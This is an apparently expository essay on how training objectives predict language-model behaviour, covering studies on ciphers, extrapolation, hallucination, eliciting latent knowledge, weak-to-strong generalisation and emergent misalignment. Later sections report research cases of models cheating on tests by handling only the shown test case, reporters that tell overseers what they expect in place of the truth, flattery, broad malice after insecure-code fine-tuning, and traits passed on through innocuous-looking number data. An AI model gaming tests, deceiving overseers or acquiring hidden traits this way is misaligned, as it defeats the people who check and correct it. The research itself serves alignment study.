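Language models prepare for text they haven't reached yet, which can look like an attempt to control it. Attention in a transformer lets the computation at each position use results from earlier positions. Pre-training adds up the losses at all positions, so the gradient from the loss on a later word flows back into the earlier computations used to predict that word.

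Suppose the network can use some of its capacity at one position either to lower the loss there by 0.05 or to compute something that lowers the loss five words later by 0.30. Training favours the second use. The network then gives up a little accuracy on one word for more accuracy on another, so its internal computations aren't strictly myopic, although they don't change the text it is predicting.

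Pre-training does penalise changing a prediction in order to change the text, as porby pointed out. Suppose that at some point 60% of training passages continue with a standard legal notice, which is very easy to predict, and 40% continue with a story, which is hard. If the model gives the notice a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.60, its expected loss at that point rises from 0.673 to 0.984, and its later loss doesn't fall, because the training text is fixed.

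*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) investigated the internal kind of preparation. It considered two explanations for why earlier positions hold information useful for later ones. Under "pre-caching", the model computes things at one position that are useless there but will help later. Under "breadcrumbs", the information that helps with the current word also happens to help with later words. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained some models with the gradient from later positions blocked, so that training did not reward an early computation for being useful later.

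They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task designed to require it. On ordinary text, their results fitted the breadcrumbs explanation better, although pre-caching increased with model size. This supports the account of the gradient above, since pre-caching is the part that depends on the blocked signal.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined planning in text the model itself was writing. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

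These interventions are good evidence that the model used a representation of the last word to choose the words before it. That comes close to an internal goal, though a very local one. One would also expect this from a good predictor of poetry, because poets choose the middle of a line to suit its rhyme. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after pre-training, so the experiment can't show which phase produced the planning.

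Neither study shows that a model wants text to be predictable. Showing that would require cases where the more predictable text is not what the data would lead the model to produce. At the fork between the legal notice and the story, a model that matched its data would give the notice a probability of 0.60. A model that wanted easy text and expected its own output to become the next input would give the notice a higher probability, and would switch its preference to the story if the researchers made stories easier to predict than notices.

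Developers could create such a preference by accident if they ranked models by their loss on text the models had written themselves. A model that endlessly repeats one word, with a probability of 1 each time, has a loss of zero on its own text. Ordinary gradient steps on a model's own unfiltered samples don't push it towards such repetition. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.60, the word turns up in 60% of its samples, so the average gradient is zero, although chance can still make the probabilities drift.

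## When the training objective predicts behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Clark's nutcracker is a bird that buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later. Anyone who knows this can guess that it has a good memory for places, without any view about what the bird wants. In tests of spatial memory, it does beat the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried seeds. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue for studying language models in the same way, by identifying the problem that training posed and working out which tasks should be easy or hard for a model trained on it.

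McCoy, Yao and colleagues call this the teleological approach. It resembles philosophers' explanations of hearts by their function. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the journal version of the work, describes it as analysing "the goal that they were trained to accomplish", where "they" refers to the language models. The goal belongs to the training, and the approach works the same way whether or not the models also have it.

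### Ciphers and likely sentences

Their running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. Hardly anyone uses rot-2, although it is no more complicated. A person who knows the method can decode any shift and any sentence about equally well. From the fact that language models learn by predicting words in internet text, McCoy and colleagues predicted three departures from this:

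- A model will do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, because its training text contains more examples of them.
- It will do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the input fully determines the answer.
- It will sometimes do better when the input is a likely piece of text, but this effect will be smaller.

The prediction about likely answers comes from Bayes' theorem. The probability of an answer given the input is proportional to the probability of the input given the answer, times the probability of the answer on its own. Only one sentence fits a given cipher text, so the last factor would make no difference if the network could judge exactly how well each sentence fits. Its estimates are never exact, and any error allows the last factor to affect the network's output.

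Take the sentence "Well, if they don't code, so be it." In rot-13, "code" is "pbqr" and "come" is "pbzr". Suppose that the network's imperfect grasp of the cipher gives "pbqr" a probability of 0.95 if the word is "code" and 0.01 if it is "come", and that "come" is 1,000 times as likely in that sentence. The odds are then 0.01 × 1,000 to 0.95, or about 10.5 to 1, in favour of the wrong word. With a perfect grasp of the cipher, the 0.01 would be 0 and the commonness of "come" wouldn't matter. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network computes these two factors, only that its behaviour should look as if something did.)

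A rare input matters for a different reason, which is that the model has had less experience with it. For example, the model may have seen the enciphered form of "time" often and that of "emit" hardly ever. This should matter only in tasks that depend on experience with particular strings, whereas a rare answer is a handicap whenever the model is unsure.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. They took likely sentences from a news site and made unlikely ones by replacing some of the words with implausible words of the same length, then shuffling the result. One example is "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table gives some of GPT-4's results from 2023.

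| Task | Common or likely case | Accuracy | Rare or unlikely case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Likely answer | 51% | Unlikely answer | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely answer | 97% | Unlikely answer | 53% |
| Put English into Pig Latin | Most common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
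| Encode in rot-13 | Likely input | 21% | Unlikely input | 11% |

Two of the tests suggest that difficulty alone does not explain GPT-4's lower accuracy on rare tasks. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored below 3% on every shift except 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large sample of web text. In the sorting test, alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order in that sample, but ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in one direction and 80% in the other.

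The models' mistakes also fit what the training objective predicts. When McCoy and colleagues enciphered sentences containing one implausible word, both models wrote a similar but more plausible word more often than the right one. GPT-4, for example, decoded "of their owl" as "of their own". It was much worse at decoding rot-10, and its answers there were often famous sayings unrelated to the input, including "To be, or not to be". This is what we would expect if its answers depended very little on the enciphered text and a lot on how common the answer was.

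Some results fit less well. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web sample, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents from the sample, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. GPT-4 also decoded "decision" as "decryption", a much rarer word, apparently because the instructions had mentioned ciphers. The analysis covers only next-word prediction, not the later training that makes a model follow instructions.

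### What happened with reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was a harder test because OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of the work using an early version, o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

The model still did better when the answer was likely. On the cipher task, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On all four tasks tested, it also tended to use more tokens in its hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

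With o1, the gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed. On the original test sets, o1 did about equally well on both, but its scores were so close to perfect that a difference might not have shown. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with the letter i, o1 did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On rot-13 and the rarer rot-12, it scored similarly when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better on rot-13 when the answer was an unlikely one. For acronyms, o1 got 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more tokens on the second letters.

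This is roughly what the approach predicts for a system trained in two ways. It should be good at step-by-step tasks and keep some traits of next-word prediction. The prediction is rather loose, though, since almost any mixture of the two would have fitted it.

The figures for GPT-4 and o1-preview aren't evidence about the models people use in late 2026. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six newer models. Their accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of it, and two Claude models made no mistakes under either setting. The test had only five items and didn't vary how common the right answer was, so it can't show whether models still do better when the right answer is a likely one. The high scores suggest that finding out will require harder tasks than counting letters.

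### The best constant answer

A scrambled sentence in rot-13 is unusual, but it still consists of English words and a known cipher. For inputs that resemble almost nothing in the training set, we can make a cruder prediction.

Suppose that 70% of the labels in a skin classifier's training set are "benign", and that the classifier had to give the same output for every photograph. As with the blurred photograph, the output with the lowest average training loss would be a probability of 0.7 for "benign". Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this output the optimal constant solution. They found that networks' outputs tend to move towards it as inputs become less like the training data. Given a picture of random static, the classifier should therefore output something near 0.7, and a hospital that uses the more probable label will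 see "benign".

They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and several network designs. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training inputs. The more reliably the classifier told the two apart, the closer the main network's outputs were to the best constant.

Some of the networks predicted a mean and a standard deviation, and for them the best constant prediction has a large standard deviation. The standard deviation they predicted grew as the inputs got stranger. The simpler explanation, that strange inputs just produce small outputs, wouldn't account for this growth.

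Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds a list of constants, called biases. Training tunes the weights to patterns in the training data. Under the proposed mechanism, an unfamiliar input produces patterns that the weights barely respond to, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases make up most of the output.

Suppose the skin classifier's bias on the logit for "benign" is 0.85. On familiar photographs, the signal might add 4 for a typical mole and subtract 4 for a typical cancer, so the probabilities of "benign" are 0.99 and 0.04. If the signal shrinks to a tenth of that size, they become 0.78 and 0.61. With no signal, the bias alone makes both 0.7.

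It is still unclear why the biases should add up to the best constant. Kang and colleagues measured the sum and found that it closely matched the best constant in the networks they examined. Their theoretical result covers only idealised networks of the kind that the maximum-margin theorems describe, with one bias at the end. It implies that the bias depends only on the labels of the training examples nearest the boundary, so the match follows only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

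In the two-weight model that started from (0, 0), the signal shrinks on (2, −1), but the model outputs 0 rather than 5, the best constant for its one example, because it has no bias to supply that constant. The loss and the labels determine which constant is best, but the drift towards it depends on the network's design and the optimiser.

### Changing the fallback by changing the loss

If the mechanism is right, engineers can choose what a network does with unfamiliar inputs by choosing a loss for which the best constant prediction is a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues tried this with a scoring scheme of 1 point for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. They trained networks to predict the points for each option, then selected the option with the highest prediction.

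For the skin classifier, always answering "benign" would earn 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4), or −0.5 points on average. Always answering "malignant" would earn −2.5. Declining earns 0, so a network whose predictions have drifted to these averages would decline. An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy would still answer "benign", because none of its training labels is "decline".

In the experiments, the points-based networks declined to answer more often as the images became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never declined. The two did about equally well on familiar images, so those scores gave no sign of the difference, but one could have predicted it by working out the best constant output for each loss.

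One exception is adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to raise the network's loss. These moved a digit classifier's outputs further from the best constant than ordinary images did, and the internal signal grew instead of shrinking. The other exception is a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Its outputs drifted towards the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but the predicted ages rose when they added speckled noise. Kang and colleagues guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

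The age network example should concern the hospital because, by the same reasoning, the skin classifier might not return to 0.7 when given a photograph of a ruler on a wooden desk. If its ruler detector still responds, the classifier could confidently output "malignant". Kang and colleagues say they can't yet specify which kinds of unfamiliar input lead to the constant.

### Blind guesses by language models

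A fine-tuned language model is trained on two datasets, so it isn't obvious which constant it should fall back on. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a small part of the fine-tuning data determines this constant, the questions that the model couldn't answer before fine-tuning.

The pre-trained network already contains useful links between familiar questions and their answers, which fine-tuning can build on, but it has few such links for unfamiliar questions. The easiest way to lower the loss on unfamiliar questions is a blind guess, the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest average loss across those questions. The hypothesis is that the model learns this guess during fine-tuning and repeats it when it is later given unfamiliar questions.

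To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. In one version, the four letters were equally common as answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions. In another, the letters were equally common among familiar questions, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, half of each. On those unfamiliar questions, a guess that splits its probability evenly between B and C has a loss of 0.693, compared with 1.386 for one that spreads it evenly over all four letters. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

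They also used open-ended trivia questions. A model fine-tuned on the true answer to every question made up wrong answers more often as the questions got less familiar. When the label for each unfamiliar training question was "I don't know", the model gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and its use of the phrase didn't depend on familiarity. This control shows that the second model's behaviour wasn't simply due to how often "I don't know" appeared in its training data.

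Reinforcement learning gave similar results. With four options, a random guess averages −1.75 points if a right answer earns 2 and a wrong one loses 3. Guessing therefore scores better than declining if declining also loses 3 points, but worse if declining loses nothing. The models guessed in the first case and declined in the second. In these experiments, at least, one could predict the invented answers from the labels or the points, whereas people who see a chatbot invent a date of birth might attribute it to an unwillingness to admit ignorance.

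### Memorising sources or learning the rule

The predictions so far have used only the loss and the data. Research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input text, shows why these aren't always enough to predict its behaviour.

In the earlier example of As and Bs from sources with every possible share of As, the best probability for another A after seven As and three Bs was 0.67. Suppose instead that the training data contained only two sources, one with 80% As and one with 20%. A model that has memorised both sources calculates that the same sequence is 256 times as likely to come from the 80% source, and predicts another A with probability 0.80. This is the better method on the training data. But on a new source with 60% As, the memorising model will stay near 0.80 however long the sequence gets, while the general rule from the earlier example gives 0.598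 after 60 As and 40 Bs.

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on tasks of this sort, varying the number of sources and the length of training. They compared the transformers' outputs with those of an ideal memorising predictor and an ideal generalising one. The transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when there were few sources and like the generalising one when there were many. With intermediate numbers, they often generalised at first and later switched to memorising, at which point they got worse on new sources.

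Memorising nearly always has the lower training loss, so a forecast from the loss alone would get the early part of training wrong. Wurgaft and colleagues borrow a method from cognitive science called rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best adaptation to the data under given constraints. One of their constraints is that training favours simple solutions. The other is that the effect of additional data tapers off. They get the following formula for the log of the odds of memorising against generalising:

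log odds = γ N^(1 − α) ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and C is the extra penalty for its complexity, which grows with the number of sources it has to store. Each predictor's complexity was estimated as the compressed size of its code and data. The model's output should be a mixture of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

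Suppose, for illustration, that γΔL is 0.1, α is 0.5 and C is 10. After 2,500 steps, the log odds are −5 and memorising has a weight of under 1%. Its weight reaches 50% at 10,000 steps and is over 99% by 22,500. If more sources double C to 20, the crossing point moves to 40,000 steps. The delay grows faster than the complexity, so with enough variety the model might never switch to memorising in practice.

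Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers for each kind of task (α, γ and one that shapes C), and the formula matched the transformers' outputs closely, with a mean R² of 0.97 on a regression task. It also predicted that the switch to memorising would come disproportionately later as the number of sources rose. Their measurements supported this, although the last two points deviated from the curve. They report that two other groups, Carroll and colleagues and Elmoznino and colleagues, reached a trade-off between loss and complexity from different theoretical starting points.

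This is better evidence for a bias towards simplicity than the argument that Hubinger and colleagues gave for predictors, because it rests on measured description lengths. But the descriptions are of two ways of predicting, not of goals, and in the settings studied, two predictors account for nearly everything the network does. The close fit is for sequences from the training sources, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave extending the formula to new sources for later work. For now, the formula predicts which method a network has learned, and one has to infer from the method how the network will treat a new source.

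### A motive would predict much the same

A person who wanted a low loss but could read the cipher only imperfectly would also write "own" where the text had "owl". Shown a picture of static, they would also put the chance of "benign" at 0.7, and they would split their guesses between B and C on exam questions that meant nothing to them. The results are about as likely whether or not the network wants a low loss, so they give no reason to prefer a motive to the simpler explanation that training left the network with parameters that had lowered the loss on past examples.

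They show that describing a model as having a behavioural goal can be useful, but "promoting a low loss" isn't quite the right description of that goal. The correct continuation of a cipher puzzle is the decoded sentence, so GPT-4 would have had a higher loss with "own" than with "owl". McCoy and colleagues compare such errors to the human taste for fatty food, which helped people survive when food was scarce but harms them where such food is cheap.

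The exceptions are slight evidence against a motive. If the network wanted a low loss and couldn't make out a face under the speckles, it should have guessed the average age, but its estimates rose. A motive could still explain this if the network mistook the speckles for wrinkles, but the size of the internal signal explains the results for both blurred and speckled faces without that assumption.

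A sharper test would change what counts as a good guess after training. Suppose a researcher told the model with the B-and-C habit, in a prompt, that the answers to the hardest questions on this exam are all A or D. The test needs a case where one guess is clearly best, because the objective doesn't predict which guess the model will make when several are equally good. If the model kept guessing B and C, that would suggest a fixed response left over from fine-tuning. If it switched to A and D, it would have adapted in roughly the way Kenton and colleagues require of an agent, though a model might also have learned to follow hints simply because people in its training text do.

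## When the same loss allows different behaviour on new inputs

Suppose labellers answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 20 wrong. If the mistakes are random, nothing in a question helps to predict them, so a model minimises cross-entropy by giving the true answer a probability of 0.98 every time. Its mean loss is then 0.098, and the answer it rates more probable is always right. If the 20 mistakes instead fall on one recognisable kind of question, a model can get a lower loss by learning the pattern. A model that always gives the labellers' answer a probability of 0.99 has a mean loss of 0.010, while one that always gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 has a mean loss of 0.102.

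If the training labels contain mistakes, a model that matches them has to copy those mistakes, as in the clinician and ruler examples. But labellers may also make no mistakes on the training questions and many on harder questions later. In that case, a model that would copy the later mistakes and one that wouldn't can both match the training data and have the same training loss.

### Reporting the facts or the labeller's opinion

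*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) builds a research problem around this gap. In its example, a model predicts what the security camera in a diamond vault will show. The developers also want to ask the model whether the diamond is really there, so they train an additional part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal computations and answer questions in words. People label only scenes simple enough that they are confident of the answer, and the developers hope the reporter will also answer correctly in scenes too complicated for people to follow.

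Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and names its location as a person would, such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video and gives that answer.

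On simple scenes the translator and the simulator give the same answers, so they have the same loss. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is safe. Any labelling mistake in the training set gives the simulator a lower loss than the translator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

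Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method once they find one plausible situation where it fails. They don't claim that training would produce the simulator. To make the situation concrete, they assume that the predictor and the labeller both reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. They accept that real models will be messier, but see no reason why this would make honest reporting easier to train.

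If the data can't separate the two reporters, developers might add a term to the loss to change the inductive bias. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A simple human simulator would score badly because it ignores everything in that state except the video. But a simulator could use the rest of the state as a source of random numbers. If a viewer would be 90% sure that the diamond is there, the simulator could answer "yes" for nine-tenths of the possible states and "no" for the others. This variation would satisfy the new term but carry no information about the diamond.

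### Strong students and weak teachers

Whether real networks copy patterned mistakes is an empirical question. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI with small language models in place of fallible people. They fine-tuned a small pre-trained model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

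recovered gap = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the model with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered 0.5 of the gap. A student that only matched its data would also copy the teacher on new questions and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues expect this if the training data are unlimited. In their experiments, students nearly always beat their teachers, but by widely varying amounts.

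| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student are close in size | Recovers less |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

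The students did copy some of their teachers' errors. Suppose a teacher is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A student that copied none of its 30 errors could agree with it on at most 70 questions, so any higher agreement means shared errors. Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the teacher's accuracy. On the chatbot task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have increased the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct labels, which the set-up assumes are unavailable.

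Larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors than smaller ones did, which is hard to explain if greater capacity just makes a model fit its labels more closely. Burns and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models already represent many of the tasks well, whereas another model's errors are difficult to fit from limited data. If so, the students' inductive bias favoured the correct answer over the teacher's incorrect label. In early tests with artificial teachers, students also did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

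Adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradict the labels, can strengthen the effect. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. When teacher and student were close in size, the added term helped little and sometimes hurt performance.

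A theoretical follow-up, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. For example, suppose two questions both have the answer 1, and the student can only give the same answer to both. A teacher that answers 1 and 3 has a total squared error of 4. The student fits those labels best by answering 2 twice. Its error is then 2, which is 2 less than the teacher's, and its squared disagreement with the teacher is also 2. The student does better because it can express the correct answers but not the teacher's mistake. A student flexible enough to express both would eventually copy the mistake, so the paper warns against training too long on weak labels.

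The results are only mildly encouraging for the vault. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably have detailed representations of people, which would make a human labeller's mistakes easier to imitate than a small network's. Their student models' pre-training data also included human-level answers, so fine-tuning may only have had to bring out what the models had already learned. A reporter for a superhuman predictor would have no such answers in its pre-training data.

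### Insecure code and general malice

The fine-tuning data in those experiments at least covered the task that the researchers tested. Betley and colleagues (2025) tested a model on inputs that its fine-tuning data didn't cover at all. They fine-tuned the model to write insecure code, and it began to express malice in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. To match the data, the model only had to write insecure code when a user asked for code. The data left its behaviour in other conversations open, and one might have guessed that it would stay the same.

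In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1 with the same data. They asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each and had another language model rate the answers from 0 to 100. They excluded incoherent answers and counted those scoring below 50 as misaligned. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers in GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and a Qwen model. Fine-tuning on a matching set of secure code didn't, so training on code alone doesn't explain the effect.

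Tan and colleagues then found the same effect with harmless data, in which the assistant states odd artistic tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A control set with popular tastes did not have this effect. They suspect that the odd answers still move the model away from its helpful character. The link from odd tastes to an unhelpful character is looser than the link from sabotage to malice, and the result weakens the idea that the model merely extends "do harm" from one subject to others.

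In the most informative control, the same insecure code appears for a stated teaching purpose. Betley and colleagues found that this context prevented the broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues retested such a model and found that it still wrote insecure code about as often as a model trained without the context. When they gave it the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), it gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model never did under the same prompt. The teaching context seems to have made some of the broad misalignment depend on a cue instead of removing it entirely.

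*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues, mentions a survey taken before the original result was published, in which experts who knew the loss and the data found the result highly unexpected.

Later work has reproduced the effect many times but suggests that the exact rates are unreliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because of a difference in response length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, fine-tuning could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again.

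Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that results from the usual test for broad misalignment depend heavily on its few questions, its judge and its cut-offs, and that a model that has lost ability can be scored as malicious. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in different ways, so even a forecast that a model will become broadly misaligned is imprecise about how it will misbehave.

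### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

A model could also fit the harmful examples and change nothing else. A 2025 online post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how Soligo, Edward Turner and their colleagues produced such models. They trained on bad medical advice and added a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. These models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. Ordinary training tends to reach the broad solution even though this narrow one exists.

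The follow-up paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), reports that the broad solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. A two-parameter model shows one way a broad solution can require less change. The logit for a harmful answer is b + w on medical questions and b on all others. Before fine-tuning, b is −6 and w is 0, so a harmful answer has a probability of about 0.002 on any subject. Fine-tuning on only medical examples raises the logit on medical questions to 4, a probability of 0.98.

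Each step of gradient descent changes b and w equally, because both add to the same logit. Each therefore rises by 5, and the logit on other subjects ends at −1, a probability of 0.27, even though no training example was about those subjects. If a penalty holds b at −6, w has to rise by 10. The medical answers are the same, but the parameters move a distance of 10 instead of 7.1.

| Solution | b | w | Harmful answer, medical | Harmful answer, other subjects |
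|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −6 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −1 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | −6 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.002 |

A commenter on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard* similarly argued that a network has to learn a connection between input and output to follow a rule such as "give bad answers only about medicine", but not to change its personality. The commenter added that the distinction isn't sharp, because some personalities are conditional too, like that of someone who cheats only on hard problems.

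In the toy model, bad medical advice and hostile remarks share a parameter by assumption. In a real network, pre-training would have to supply that link. There is some evidence that a small, shared change is enough. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. They trained additions in just nine layers of a model with 14 billion parameters, and each had rank 1, which means it could change its layer's output in only one direction.

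Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions without using a penalty, by varying the learning schedule in the hope of reaching a different minimum. They found no run that was clearly better behaved in general at a similar or lower training loss. They could also predict how badly a fine-tuned model would answer each test question from the network's internal activity on that question before fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, by contrast, differed greatly from one another by chance in how they treated unfamiliar sentences. For emergent misalignment, the pre-trained network appears to determine much of the outcome. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) takes this idea further and asks whether the generalisation counts as "emergent", given how similar the data are in the base model's representations.

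### Asking for the unwanted behaviour in training

If the stated purpose of some code can change how a model behaves elsewhere, developers might be able to use this deliberately. In their method, inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues leave the training answers unchanged and add an instruction that asks for the trait they don't want the model to learn. They remove the instruction when they test the model.

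In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The three training sets differed only in the system prompt. The table gives the share of answers with only one of the two traits when the model was given a neutral prompt that it hadn't seen in training.

| System prompt in training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
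|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 96% |

With the neutral training prompt, the model mostly learned both traits. The other two models produced combinations that appear nowhere in the training answers. Matching the data would have meant capitalised Spanish in every case, provided that it meant anything for a prompt outside the training set. (The result also depends on the wording of the test prompt. Without a request to be concise, the 75% dropped to 35%.)

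Tan and colleagues attribute this to how surprising the trait is. If a model gives Spanish a probability of 0.001 under a neutral prompt, the slope of the cross-entropy is −0.999. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.98, the slope is −0.02, so the push towards Spanish is about fifty times weaker. The push towards capitals stays strong because the instruction doesn't mention them.

This explanation implies that an instruction works only if the model already connects it with the trait. Tan and colleagues tested that by first teaching a model that a character named Alice answers in German and another, Bob, answers in Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." The model still answered in Spanish as Bob, as it did when the training prompt asked for German directly. Without the first stage, a model trained under the Alice prompt answered in German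 as Bob too. But in a variant with capital letters, the Alice prompt worked much less well, so the method isn't fully predictable.

Inoculation also works against emergent misalignment. When the training prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the broad misalignment almost disappeared, but the model still wrote insecure code. A prompt mentioning that the code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a placebo with very similar wording and no mention of errors did not. This helps explain the teaching control, since a request for insecure code for a class also makes insecure answers less surprising.

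Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on four other unwanted traits. In one test, they fine-tuned a model on programming answers that all cheated by handling only the test case shown in the problem. The description "match the data" predicts that the resulting model will cheat. But when the training prompts included an instruction to write code that passes only the given test, and later prompts did not, the model cheated less than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned from the cheating answers to follow instructions and write proper code.

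They also checked whether the instructions that most strongly bring out a trait before training are the best at preventing it from spreading. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case fits poorly with the explanation based on surprise, because none of the instructions made the original Qwen model cheat, yet training with them reduced its cheating. The instructions may have made cheating more likely, but not enough to show in the answers, or the model may have learned to follow such instructions during fine-tuning.

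Small changes in wording can also matter. In a test on flattery, the training data showed the model agreeing with users who were always right. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", though nothing about the loss or the answers suggests that it would.

### A preference carried by numbers

In all these cases, the training data have some recognisable connection with the new behaviour. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also acquire a trait from data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

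1. A teacher model receives a system prompt telling it that it loves cats.
2. It continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains anything else.
3. A student model trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the prompt about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Matching these data would mean producing similar numbers, which contain no references to animals. When Tan and colleagues ran the procedure with owls and about 30,000 examples, GPT-4.1 named the owl about 10% of the time before training on the numbers and 25% afterwards.

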